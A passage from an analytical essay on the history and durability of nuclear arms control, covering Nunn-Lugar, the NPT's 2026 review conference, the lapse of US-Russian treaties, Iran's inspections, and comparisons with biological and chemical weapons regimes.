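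By May 2013 the Nunn-Lugar programme had helped deactivate 7,616 warheads and destroy 33 missile submarines, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013). These figures overstate its effect on the size of the arsenal, because START I already required large cuts and Russia would have had to retire many old weapons anyway. The programme probably achieved more by preventing theft, though nobody can count the thefts it prevented. Police caught several people with small amounts of stolen bomb-grade material in the 1990s, but there is no confirmed case of a stolen Soviet warhead, an outcome that was far from certain in 1991 given the state of the country.

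### What another government could repeat

Any government can fund meetings between its scientists and those of a rival country at very little cost. Velikhov and the Americans could act quickly in 1986 because they knew each other and had already thought about how to monitor a test site. Such meetings may achieve nothing for decades, so a government that judges them by their yearly results will probably cut them too soon.

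Inspection methods can also be reused, since the INF and START I treaties set out detailed procedures, but the willingness to accept inspection is harder to reproduce. American governments had been asking for inspections for forty years when Gorbachev agreed, and a better-drafted request would probably not have persuaded Brezhnev.

Reassurance worked well between the superpowers. President George H. W. Bush avoided celebrating when the Berlin Wall opened. In September 1991 he announced that he would withdraw most short-range nuclear weapons from American ships and foreign bases, without waiting for a treaty, and Gorbachev replied with similar cuts eight days later. But reassurance loses value if people later think it was false. In February 1990 the American secretary of state, James Baker, told Gorbachev that NATO would not move "one inch" eastward. The treaty on Germany did not cover other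 countries, and Russian and Western officials have argued about the remark ever since. Ukraine's experience after giving up nuclear weapons for a written assurance will make the next country less willing to do the same.

No policy can ensure that a rival has a reforming leader. The United States had no part in choosing Gorbachev, and the Politburo that chose him did not expect what followed. Causing a rival's decline is nearly as hard. American export controls and military competition added to Soviet costs, but most of the decline came from the Soviet economic system itself. Trying to weaken a rival in the hope of a similar result would also be dangerous, since the rival might respond as Soviet leaders did in 1983.

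Governments can at least prepare for such a chance, but the American government was only partly ready. When Gorbachev offered in April 1987 to eliminate both classes of missile worldwide, Shultz had no instructions that let him accept, and NATO did not adopt that position until June. Gorbachev wanted a treaty in 1988 to halve long-range weapons, but START I was not signed until 1991. The National Security Archive sees missed opportunities in these delays. By contrast, Nunn and Lugar had their law in place before the Soviet Union, which it was meant to help, dissolved.

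### Why so few people saw it coming

Scholars of international relations largely failed to predict the end of the Cold War. John Lewis Gaddis, who had coined the term "long peace", harshly criticized their theories after the Soviet collapse. According to International Affairs at LSE's *Understanding the End of the Cold War*, he blamed a deterministic kind of social science that had no room for the unpredictable. The political scientist Ted Hopf replied that the profession was more at fault than the theories, because it had kept scholars from asking the right questions. In *Why did we get the end of the Cold War wrong?*, Michael Cox blames the way Western specialists studied the Soviet system.

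The end of the Cold War surprised analysts because it depended on what a few people decided to do about the Soviet Union's economic decline. Lack of economic data was probably a smaller problem. The CIA overestimated the size of the Soviet economy, but its estimates showed growth slowing for decades. Even with perfect figures, an analyst in 1984 would not have known who would succeed Chernenko or how he would respond to mass protests in Leipzig in 1989.

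This should make both confident pessimists and confident optimists more careful. Someone who said in 1983 that Moscow would never admit American inspectors had 37 years of evidence and was proved wrong within five years. Anyone who predicted then that the Soviet Union would collapse peacefully within ten years would have been right, but without good grounds, and most of the explanations that now make the collapse look natural were fitted to it afterwards. CESRAN's *Understanding the End of the Cold War* credits only a few scholars with coming close, among them the sociologist Randall Collins. He had argued that the Soviet empire was overextended and would break up, but he expected this to take decades, so his forecast would not have helped an American negotiator in 1987 decide whether to trust Gorbachev.

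## Have the agreements lasted?

A treaty that holds for thirty years and then lapses may only have postponed the danger. The case for optimism therefore depends on restraints that last, or at least leave the world safer after they end. The NPT is still in force, but the treaties that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons have all ended.

### The high point

The NPT's first term ran out in 1995, and its members had to decide how long to extend it. Many non-nuclear governments preferred a series of fixed terms, because they could then threaten not to renew the treaty if the nuclear powers kept their arsenals. The United States and its allies wanted it to be permanent. Jayantha Dhanapala, the Sri Lankan diplomat who presided, secured a permanent extension without a vote by combining it with other commitments. The nuclear powers promised to finish a complete test ban by 1996 and to pursue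 disarmament. A resolution meant to win over Arab governments, which objected to Israel's bomb, called for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

The treaty's extension remains in force, but the promises that accompanied it have not been fulfilled. Governments signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but it still needs ratification by nine states, including the United States, Russia and China, before it can take effect. The Middle Eastern zone does not exist. By agreeing to the extension, non-nuclear states had given up their best means of pressure, which explains some of the bitterness at later conferences.

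The treaty has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Only India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have never joined. The count includes North Korea, because the members have never agreed whether its withdrawal was valid.

Inspections also improved. After the discovery of Iraq's secret programme, the IAEA's board approved a model "Additional Protocol" in 1997. A state that accepts it has to declare much more, including its uranium mines and its manufacture of centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit undeclared places at short notice, often 24 hours, and wipe surfaces for traces of enriched uranium. About 140 states have brought the protocol into force, but Brazil and Egypt have declined it. Iran signed it in 2003 but never ratified it, and stopped applying it in 2021.

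### How the limits on the superpowers ended

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 was the first to end. It stopped each side from building a nationwide missile defence, so both were sure that they could retaliate. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 that the United States would withdraw, arguing that it needed protection against small attacks from countries such as North Korea. The treaty ended in June 2002. Russia responded the next day by abandoning START II, a 1993 agreement that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles but had never come into force.

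At first the damage looked slight, because Bush and Vladimir Putin had just signed a short treaty to reduce their deployed warheads. But in 2018 Putin presented new weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile, as Russia's answer to American missile defences, though Russia might have built some of the weapons anyway.

The INF Treaty ended in August 2019. The United States had accused Russia since 2014 of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a range the treaty banned, which Russia denied. The treaty's inspections had stopped in 2001, as planned, so inspectors could not check the claim on site. President Trump's government also disliked a ban that did not cover China, which had built many missiles of this class. In November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, without a nuclear warhead, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro.

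That left New START, signed in 2010, which capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed delivery systems (Al-Ahed News, *Kremlin Warns of Extremely Dangerous Nuclear Arms Control Vacuum*). It allowed a single five-year extension, which the two governments used in 2021. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation over American support for Ukraine, though he promised to respect the limits. Those limits therefore went almost unverified for the treaty's last three years, and it expired on 5 February 2026.

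### What has replaced New START

Putin had offered to keep the numerical limits for another year if the United States did the same. According to Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!*, Washington was not interested because it did not want to restrict its arsenal while China was enlarging its own. Two days after New START expired, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discussed a reported handshake deal under which neither side would do anything drastic for six months. If the deal existed, its six months ended in August. Kommersant describes the two countries as having no arms-control treaties, no unwritten understandings and no negotiations. A few older agreements survive, such as a 1971 agreement on preventing accidental war, but they do not limit arsenals.

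An expired treaty does not always lead to an arms race. The first limits on missile launchers ran out in 1977, but the American and Soviet governments kept to them while they negotiated. For years they also respected the 1979 agreement, which the US Senate never approved. In both cases the two governments still wanted the limits, but in 2026 the American government did not.

The nearest thing to a successor is the dialogue on nuclear risks that Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping promised in their Shenzhen declaration of November 2026. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) lists nuclear weapons last of four points, after one on supplies of refined petroleum. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* reports that Xi also proposed regular high-level exchanges and a channel for crises. But China still wants the United States and Russia, which have more than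 5,000 warheads each, to make substantial cuts before it accepts any limit on its 600 or so.

Russia says it cannot ignore the British and French forces, and in March France announced that it would enlarge its arsenal and stop publishing the arsenal's size. A new treaty may therefore have to be acceptable to five governments with very unequal forces, whereas the old ones required two governments to accept roughly equal numbers.

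Some reductions have outlasted the treaties. The missiles destroyed under the INF Treaty are still gone, as are most of the warheads that existed in 1986, and replacing them would take many years. But the United States and Russia could increase their deployed forces much faster by loading stored warheads onto existing missiles.

### North Korea left, Ukraine stayed

In March 1993 North Korea first announced that it was leaving the NPT, after inspectors challenged its account of its plutonium. It suspended the decision one day before the three months' notice ran out. Under a 1994 agreement, it froze plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. That deal collapsed in late 2002, when American officials said North Korea was secretly pursuing uranium enrichment. North Korea expelled the inspectors and, on 10 January 2003, announced that its withdrawal would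 take effect the next day because it had already served the rest of its notice in 1993.

The Security Council did nothing about North Korea's withdrawal from the treaty, and imposed broad sanctions only in October 2006, after the country had tested a bomb. North Korea had used the withdrawal clause in Article X just as the clause's critics feared. Yet South Korea and Japan, which had the most reason to follow North Korea out, are still members.

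The Budapest Memorandum of 1994 provided for consultations if questions arose about its commitments. Ukraine requested them when Russia took Crimea in 2014, but Russia did not attend. The only help the signatories had promised was to seek action from the Security Council, where Russia has a veto, if Ukraine faced nuclear aggression. Days before Russia invaded in 2022, President Volodymyr Zelensky said that if consultations failed again, Ukraine would have the right to doubt the whole 1994 arrangement. In 2024 he said Ukraine needed either nuclear weapons or NATO membership, then said it had chosen NATO.

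Ukraine remains a non-nuclear member of the NPT, although few members have had a stronger reason to leave. This is some evidence of the treaty's strength, but Ukraine also depends on Western governments that would oppose a Ukrainian bomb.

### The conference of 2026

NPT members hold a review conference about every five years and adopt a final document only by consensus. The eleventh conference met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026 and failed to agree on one. The main dispute was over the clause "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons" in the last draft. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that, according to diplomats, the American delegation insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected the clause and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear plants.

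The clause mostly restated what Article II already requires of every non-nuclear member. But it singled out one country, and the word "never" went further than the treaty, which lets members leave.

Do Hung Viet, the Vietnamese president of the conference, had already dropped paragraphs on North Korea and on the Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine from the draft. He decided not to submit it for adoption. In *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, an observer's account of the final day, Elbahtimy (2026) points out that this spared the United States or Iran from having to block the draft publicly. Elbahtimy also found that many of the treaty's usual supporters hardly cared by then, because the text had become so weak.

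The five nuclear-weapon states had done much to weaken the text. They accused one another of nuclear build-ups and, in one case, a secret test, but Flatoff and Kimball report that they worked together to remove specific commitments on disarmament. Earlier drafts had called for a successor to New START and stated that the treaty's indefinite extension did not imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons, but both passages were cut. Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) notes that the final draft did not even call for negotiations on disarmament, which Article VI already requires. This fits Hedley Bull's view of the 1960s agreements as a defence of the existing distribution of power. Despite American objections, however, the majority kept language supporting the test ban.

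It was the third failure in a row. The United States had blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed conference on the Middle Eastern zone, and Russia had blocked it in 2022 over references to Zaporizhzhia. Elbahtimy thinks the treaty's strength depends on its members' continued political investment, and that the failures show this investment is shrinking. He rejects the argument that the treaty works well without these documents. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, stressed that the legal obligations remain but urged members to take the failures very seriously.

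The longer record is more reassuring. Only four of the eleven conferences, in 1975, 1985, 2000 and 2010, ended with an agreed review of the treaty. Yet dozens of countries joined the treaty in the years around the failed conferences of 1980 and 1990. A single failed conference is therefore weak evidence that the treaty is failing, though three in a row are somewhat stronger evidence. The next chance to reach an agreed review comes in 2031.

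### Iran, a member without inspections

Iran has belonged to the NPT since 1970. In 2015 it accepted strict limits on uranium enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. Trump abandoned that agreement in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to the 90 per cent that bomb designers prefer.

The 2025 dates below come from the Persian version of the IAEA report of 13 November 2026, which Tabnak published as *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026).

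| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | The IAEA's board finds Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, over undeclared nuclear material |
| 13–24 June 2025 | Israel bombs Iranian nuclear sites, and the United States joins in on 22 June; the IAEA then withdraws its inspectors |
| 2 July 2025 | Iran's president signs a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA |
| 9 September 2025 | Iran and the IAEA agree in Cairo on procedures for inspections |
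| 20 November 2025 | The board asks for a full account of Iran's uranium, and Iran declares the Cairo agreement void |
| 28 February 2026 | The United States and Israel begin a second war against Iran |
| September 2026 | The board refers Iran to the Security Council |

The referral was the first in two decades. It passed by 23 votes, with Russia, China and Niger against, according to *Iranian Lawmakers Submit Bill Seeking NPT Withdrawal* by Al-Ahed News, an outlet close to Hezbollah, Iran's Lebanese ally.

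Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the bombing of June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged the three Iranian enrichment plants known to be operating. Iran has not told inspectors what became of its highly enriched uranium. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) puts the stock at about 440 kilograms (972 pounds), enriched to as much as 60 per cent. If all of it were at 60 per cent, it would contain about 264 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times the IAEA's threshold for one bomb. Inspectors had been checking this material before the attacks, so the bombing reduced both Iran's capacity to make a weapon and outsiders' knowledge of its uranium.

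No inspector has entered an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). In the quarter before the board's November meeting, inspectors visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr.

None of this proves that Iran is building a bomb. IAEA head Rafael Grossi said in October that he saw no sign that Iran was trying to repair or rebuild its damaged plants, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026). His November report concluded only that the agency could not rule out diversion of nuclear material.

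Iran says that inspections cannot resume until the war ends permanently. By early December the head of its atomic energy organisation was also demanding that the IAEA first condemn the attacks, according to The Jewish Press editorial *Debunking Iran’s Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026), which treats the demand as a pretext. Iranian diplomats have also argued that inspectors' findings could help an enemy choose targets. Soviet officials had the same worry in 1946, but Iran's is less hypothetical because its sites have already been attacked twice.

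At the start of December 2026, Iran was still a party to the NPT and its leaders had not decided to leave, but members of its parliament had been drafting withdrawal bills since March. Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT* quotes one lawmaker, Ebrahim Rezaei, who said the treaty had "brought us no benefit" because it had not protected Iran from attack by nuclear powers. According to Vesti.bg's *Иранският парламент е готов спешно да приеме закон за излизане от ДНЯО* (2026), the head of the parliament's security committee said on 23 November that parliament would urgently pass a law once the country's leaders decided to leave.

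The former Iranian diplomat Hossein Mousavian argues that Iran should stay in the treaty. In an essay summarised in Tabnak's *نباید در دام ساخت بمب اتمی بیفتیم/ خطر جنگ دوباره جدی است*, he warns that leaving to build a bomb could bring on another attack before Iran had a usable deterrent. He is probably right about that, but fear of attack is a much weaker reason to stay than the benefits the treaty was supposed to offer, and it could disappear if Iran's leaders came to expect an attack whatever they did.

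### Erosion, or a promise still kept?

Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association argues in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (2026) that the agreements are eroding. He notes that the United States and Russia have no agreed nuclear limits for the first time since 1972, that none of the nuclear-armed states are negotiating any, and that Trump has threatened to resume nuclear testing. He thinks none of the five recognised nuclear powers can credibly claim to be meeting its obligation to disarm. Nakamitsu adds that these five are wrong to assume other countries will keep their side of the treaty regardless.

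Roswell Gilpatric's committee made much the same prediction in the 1960s, and it proved wrong. Disarmament has not prevented proliferation either. After the deepest cuts to nuclear arsenals in history, India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998 and North Korea left the treaty in 2003. None of this is surprising if Matthew Harries is right that most governments signed the treaty because of their neighbours. Failure to disarm causes resentment, but there is little evidence so far that it causes proliferation.

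The treaty looks more durable when judged by its central promise, that non-nuclear members will not build the bomb. In the 35 years since the Cold War, North Korea is the only country to have joined the treaty, left it and acquired a bomb. Mousavian complains of the treaty's double standards, but also says that it is not necessarily near collapse and that most non-nuclear states still abstain from nuclear weapons. That is the better description of the NPT at the end of 2026, although the limits on American and Russian nuclear weapons did not last.

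Good compliance is limited reassurance, however. A country that wanted to leave would prepare quietly first, so the record could look excellent until shortly before it changed. Some developments would help to show which reading is right:

- **An Iranian withdrawal.** Alone, it would resemble North Korea's. It would be much more serious if Saudi Arabia followed, since its crown prince said in 2018 that his country would match an Iranian bomb.
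- **An American ally seeking weapons.** In polls, around 70 per cent of South Koreans favour having their own. President Yoon Suk-yeol raised the possibility in January 2023, then reaffirmed the NPT that April in return for closer consultation with Washington. If South Korea left, it would show that a member in good standing, with American troops on its soil, no longer felt safe without a bomb. That would be stronger evidence of collapse than anything Iran could do.
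- **More members restricting inspections without leaving.** Iran has kept inspectors away from its most important sites for eighteen months and is still a party. If others copied it, the treaty could keep all 191 members while nobody could check what they were doing.
- **An accounting for Iran's uranium.** If inspectors returned and found all of it, the treaty would have survived the bombing of a member's safeguarded plants by two nuclear-armed states, one of which helped to write it.

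## Were nuclear weapons an easy technology to control?

Nuclear bombs were unusually well suited to control, at least at first. They need a material that is not found in nature, and for decades only a huge industrial effort could produce it. If this explains much of the record since 1945, efforts to control other technologies will probably be less successful.

### What made the bomb controllable

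Seven features of the technology helped:

- Fissile material was scarce. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is the right isotope, and plutonium has to come from a reactor. The other parts of a bomb, such as explosives and electronics, have many ordinary uses, so inspectors could ignore most of industry and keep track of one kind of material.
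- The plants were large and hard to hide. The first American enrichment complex used nearly three times as much electricity as the city of Detroit, according to a passage quoted by Milan (2025), in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*. Other governments had a good chance of noticing such a plant, and years in which to react.
- Bombs were expensive. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in the money of the time. Poor countries could not afford anything similar, and richer ones had to give up other weapons to pay for it.
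- Few countries could make the equipment. A handful of exporting governments could therefore agree on conditions of sale, and a refusal could delay a buyer for years.
- Governments owned the weapons and most of the plants that made bomb material. A treaty binds governments, and they could carry out this one by giving orders to their own employees. No company had a market in bombs to defend.
- Everyone knew what the weapon did. After Hiroshima, officials who wanted restraint did not have to rely on a forecast of harm.
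- There was a usable line between power reactors and bombs. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to less than 5 per cent, and the plutonium in their spent fuel is no use for a bomb until a special plant extracts it. Countries could therefore give up the bomb and keep the electricity.

The distinction between reactors and bombs was the weakest of these advantages. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023), a study of which weapons governments have managed to limit, classes nuclear technology among those whose military use is hard to tell from civilian use. It quotes a 1963 American estimate that the early stages of a plutonium weapons programme were "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program". Governments could rely on the distinction only because states let inspectors check it.

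Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, suggest another advantage. Once a superpower could retaliate after any attack, one more warhead was worth little to it, so it could accept limits. This helps explain the cuts of 1991, but the combined arsenals kept growing until 1986, long after both sides could retaliate.

### Centrifuges and the Khan network

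A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas extremely fast in a rotor. The heavier isotope drifts outwards, leaving the gas near the centre slightly richer in the isotope a bomb needs. One machine achieves very little, so engineers connect hundreds or thousands in a chain. The process uses a small fraction of the electricity that the older method, gaseous diffusion, required, and it is hard for outsiders to detect.

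Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT who had advised the State Department, thinks the centrifuge has undermined the usual approach to non-proliferation. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he argues that nearly any state could build the basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help or materials that export controls could stop. In the passage Milan quotes, Kemp says a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that enriches enough uranium for one bomb a year. It would fit in a school cafeteria, run on a single diesel generator and cost perhaps $20 million. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports his finding that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources.

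The centrifuge also made it harder to distinguish making reactor fuel from making bombs. The same machines can do both, and enriching uranium to reactor grade takes about two-thirds of the work of enriching it to bomb grade.

Abdul Qadeer Khan showed that the technology could be sold as well. Khan was a Pakistani metallurgist who worked in the 1970s for a Dutch firm that helped develop centrifuges for Urenco, a European enrichment company. He took designs and lists of suppliers back to Pakistan, where he ran the enrichment programme. From the late 1980s he and his associates supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, using middlemen in Dubai and a workshop in Malaysia. In October 2003 American and allied officials diverted a Libya-bound ship carrying centrifuge parts, and inspectors later found that Libya had also received a bomb design. Khan confessed on television in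 February 2004, and Pakistan's president pardoned him.

Export controls rely on a few governments controlling the supply, but Khan bought parts from private firms in many countries. Some of those firms may not have known what the parts were for. It is still uncertain how far he acted for his own government.

Kemp may exaggerate how easy enrichment has become, since Iran and Libya would probably not have paid Khan for something they could easily have made themselves. Libya spent years and a great deal of money, but most of its equipment was still in crates when it gave up. Kemp himself said in MIT News' *3 Questions* that running a research programme is still difficult, and that this seems to have held back Libya and possibly Iraq. In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, former British diplomat Peter Jenkins praises Kemp's article but doubts that it will settle whether to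 restrict technology or to change governments' reasons for wanting the bomb, a question that has divided American specialists since 1945.

The number of nuclear states supports Kemp's emphasis on motives. He dates the end of the technical barrier to the 1970s and 1980s. If that barrier had been the main restraint, many more countries should have built bombs afterwards, but only North Korea has become a nuclear state since the 1980s. Italy and Sweden both developed centrifuges but did not go on to build bombs.

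The early difficulty may still have mattered because it gave governments about 25 years to create the treaty, the inspections and the alliances before bombs became easier to make. A technology that is cheap and easy to copy from the start would not give governments that time.

### Why inspection is hard to agree on

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that governments refuse to let inspectors look wherever they like because an inspector who can catch cheating may also learn how to attack them. The usual explanation for the lack of arms control is that each side fears the other will cheat. Coe and Vaynman think this is incomplete, because a government could remove that fear by allowing such inspections.

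A simplified version of their model shows how much inspection a deal needs. Suppose that a deal saves the two sides 10 in total. A secret weapons programme costs 1 a year and has a one-in-ten chance of succeeding each year, and success would leave the cheat 40 better off than being punished. A year of cheating then has an expected gain of 3, which is a tenth of 40, less the 1 spent on the programme. The other side can offer at most 10 as a reward for compliance, so to deter cheating, the chance of losing that reward must be at least 30 per cent.

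A successful programme becomes known without inspection, which accounts for 10 of the 30 percentage points. To make up the other 20 points, inspectors must catch at least 22 per cent of the programmes that have not yet succeeded. If success were worth 80 instead of 40, they would have to catch 67 per cent.

Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspection revealed nothing except cheating, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible, however tempting it was to cheat. But inspection usually reveals other things too, and if a state allows too much of it, its rival will prefer using what it has learned to keeping the agreement. A deal is therefore possible only if the inspected state can safely allow enough inspection to deter cheating.

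Iraq is their clearest case. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it went on obstructing inspectors. The CIA had penetrated the inspection teams while the United States was trying to bring down Saddam Hussein. The office that had hidden the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam, so inspectors could not investigate the programmes without learning about his security. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and this contributed to the 2003 war.

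Governments could check compliance with the naval treaties signed at Washington in 1922 and London in 1930 without inspectors. A battleship took years to build, usually in plain sight, so spies and newspapers were enough. The same governments reached no agreement to limit armies or aircraft, which would have required inspectors. British ministers did not want anyone to see how poorly stocked their forces were, since France might then have stopped trusting Britain's promise to defend it.

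Coe and Vaynman use the INF Treaty to show that the obstacle can shrink. American officials devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a Soviet factory was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders also decided that their generals' objections had more to do with hiding incompetence than with protecting the country. Nobody could have predicted that change of opinion by studying the missiles. Vaynman's later book gives more weight to politics. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026), it argues that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or by social unrest can make arms control possible.

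### Which technologies suit a treaty

Vaynman and Volpe ask which weapons are especially hard to inspect without exposing secrets. They judge each technology by how easily an observer can tell its military use from its civilian use, and by how widely armed forces and industry use it. Inspectors have to look more closely when the two uses are hard to tell apart, and that closer look exposes more secrets when the technology is widely used.

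They examined 24 technologies in 29 episodes. The table shows seven of them, with their ratings in simplified form.

| Technology | Easy to tell military from civilian use? | Widely used? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles, since about 1970 | yes | no | limits, at first without inspectors |
| Battleships, 1920s | yes | yes, as ships | limits without inspectors |
| Nuclear material | no | no | limits with close inspection |
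| Chemical weapons | no | in industry, but not in armed forces | a ban with inspection |
| Biotechnology, since 1953 | no | yes | a ban without inspection |
| Anti-satellite weapons, since 1970 | no | yes | three rounds of failed talks |
| Cyber weapons | no | yes | no agreement |

Nuclear programmes were easier to inspect than the blurred line between their civilian and military uses would suggest, because they were separate from other military activity. An inspector at an enrichment plant learns almost nothing about tanks or aircraft. West German officials complained in 1967 that Soviet inspectors might steal industrial secrets, but did not mention any wider danger to their defences. They also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany had no bomb.

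Military and civilian space technology became harder to tell apart over time. In the 1960s, intelligence agencies could easily distinguish scientific satellites from military ones. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and both armed forces and companies depended on satellites. The Soviet Union wanted the American Space Shuttle to count as a weapon. In 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a full ban on anti-satellite weapons and that inspections would reveal too much.

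These ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and the history of one technology can support more than one explanation. A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, but limits succeeded in 1972. Vaynman and Coe attribute the change to better satellite surveillance. Vaynman and Volpe put more weight on a change in the missiles, which no longer looked like space launchers once the Soviet Union began to put them in underground silos. Both changes happened at about the same time, and either could have been enough to make limits possible.

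### A ban without inspectors

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme. At about the same time, the Soviet government decided to build a large one (Zilinskas, 2016, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*). Both governments then signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile these weapons. The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of breaking it can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

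In 1974 the Soviet government founded Biopreparat, officially a civilian pharmaceutical organisation, which came to employ 30,000 to 40,000 people. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* reports nearly 50 institutes and factories that worked on weapons under civilian cover, plus five military sites. In *Biohazard*, Alibek, who was Biopreparat's first deputy chief from 1988 to 1992, describes more than forty sites across Russia and Kazakhstan and says that nearly every important branch of government was involved.

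In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth, but they had no right to inspect the site. The West learned how big the Soviet biological weapons programme was only when the biologist Vladimir Pasechnik defected in 1989, and Ken Alibek confirmed it after he left in 1992. Most of what outsiders know concerns Biopreparat, one part of the programme. The Defence Ministry ran a larger and more important part, which remains unknown in the open literature, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies.

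American policy may have made matters worse. The researchers Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas found that in the late 1960s the United States fed Moscow false hints of a secret American biological weapons programme. They call this "a horrendous mistake" because it may have strengthened a Soviet belief that the Americans were cheating too (summary in the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*). Without inspections, Soviet officials could not reliably find out that they were wrong.

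Inspectors might not have found Biopreparat either. A fermenter that makes vaccine can also grow anthrax, workers can sterilise it in hours, and a country can keep a small sample and grow a stockpile when it wants one. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system, partly because it feared that inspections would expose its biotechnology companies' secrets. Vaynman and Volpe would expect this from a technology that is both ambiguous and widespread. They count the convention as support for their theory because it could not be verified. That is a little generous, since the theory also implies that such agreements should hardly ever exist.

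### A ban with inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997. Its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), is modelled on the IAEA. The convention's 193 members declare their weapons and relevant factories, and inspectors visit the sites and watch the weapons being destroyed. A member can also demand a surprise inspection of another, though none did in the first 25 years. Chemical companies helped to shape the rules so that visits would not expose trade secrets.

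The Chemical Weapons Convention has had impressive results. Members declared more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, mostly Russian and American. Russia announced that it had destroyed the last of its declared stock in 2017, and the United States did so in 2023, both well after the original deadline of 2007. The convention does not deserve all the credit, because Congress had already ordered the destruction of the older American weapons in 1985, and many were leaking. But without the convention, each country would have been much less sure of what the other was doing.

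Chemical weapons were easier to control than biological ones partly because an army needs them in bulk. Thousands of tonnes of nerve agent require depots and guards and take years to burn or neutralise, so inspectors are much more likely to find them than a few grams of a biological agent.

The violations fit this pattern. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but OPCW investigators later concluded that its forces had kept using sarin and chlorine. Members suspended its voting rights in 2021. Britain accused Russia of using a nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018, months after Russia declared that it had destroyed its stockpile. In 2024 the United States accused Russian forces of using a choking agent in Ukraine. Russia denies both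 charges.

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares the biological and chemical weapons conventions with the IAEA, the START treaties and an export-control group called the Wassenaar Arrangement. It concludes that verification is essential and that the lack of it has undermined the biological convention. The comparison offers some support for this, but governments agree to inspections mostly where inspection is practical and the weapon is not vital to them, so those agreements might have done better even without inspections.

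The Iranian and Soviet cases also show that inspectors seldom make the first discovery. An exiled opposition group revealed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and defectors exposed Biopreparat. After the Iranian disclosure, the IAEA could send people to check, report a breach and start a process that led to sanctions, but nobody had the authority to do the same after Sverdlovsk.

### Weapons without a substitute

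Discouragingly, Emery-Xu and colleagues find "no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology" for which they had no ready substitute. The claim concerns development, so limits on the number or use of a weapon are not counterexamples. It also does not cover weaker states, which can often rely on a great power to protect them.

On their account, the biological convention was possible because nuclear weapons served the same purpose better. They cite British analysts who thought germ weapons would add almost nothing to the deterrence provided by the hydrogen bomb. That explains British and American behaviour well. But the Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear weapons and still employed tens of thousands of people to make biological ones, so it evidently did not regard nuclear weapons as a replacement. The Soviet case is more like a confirmation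 of their account than a counterexample, because the great power that wanted biological weapons kept them.

The ABM Treaty is harder for them to explain. They describe it as a limit on deployment, but Article V also banned both sides from developing or testing missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. The treaty lasted thirty years. They can still reply that missile defence hardly worked in 1972, and that the United States withdrew once the technology looked more promising.

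Other candidates fall short in different ways:

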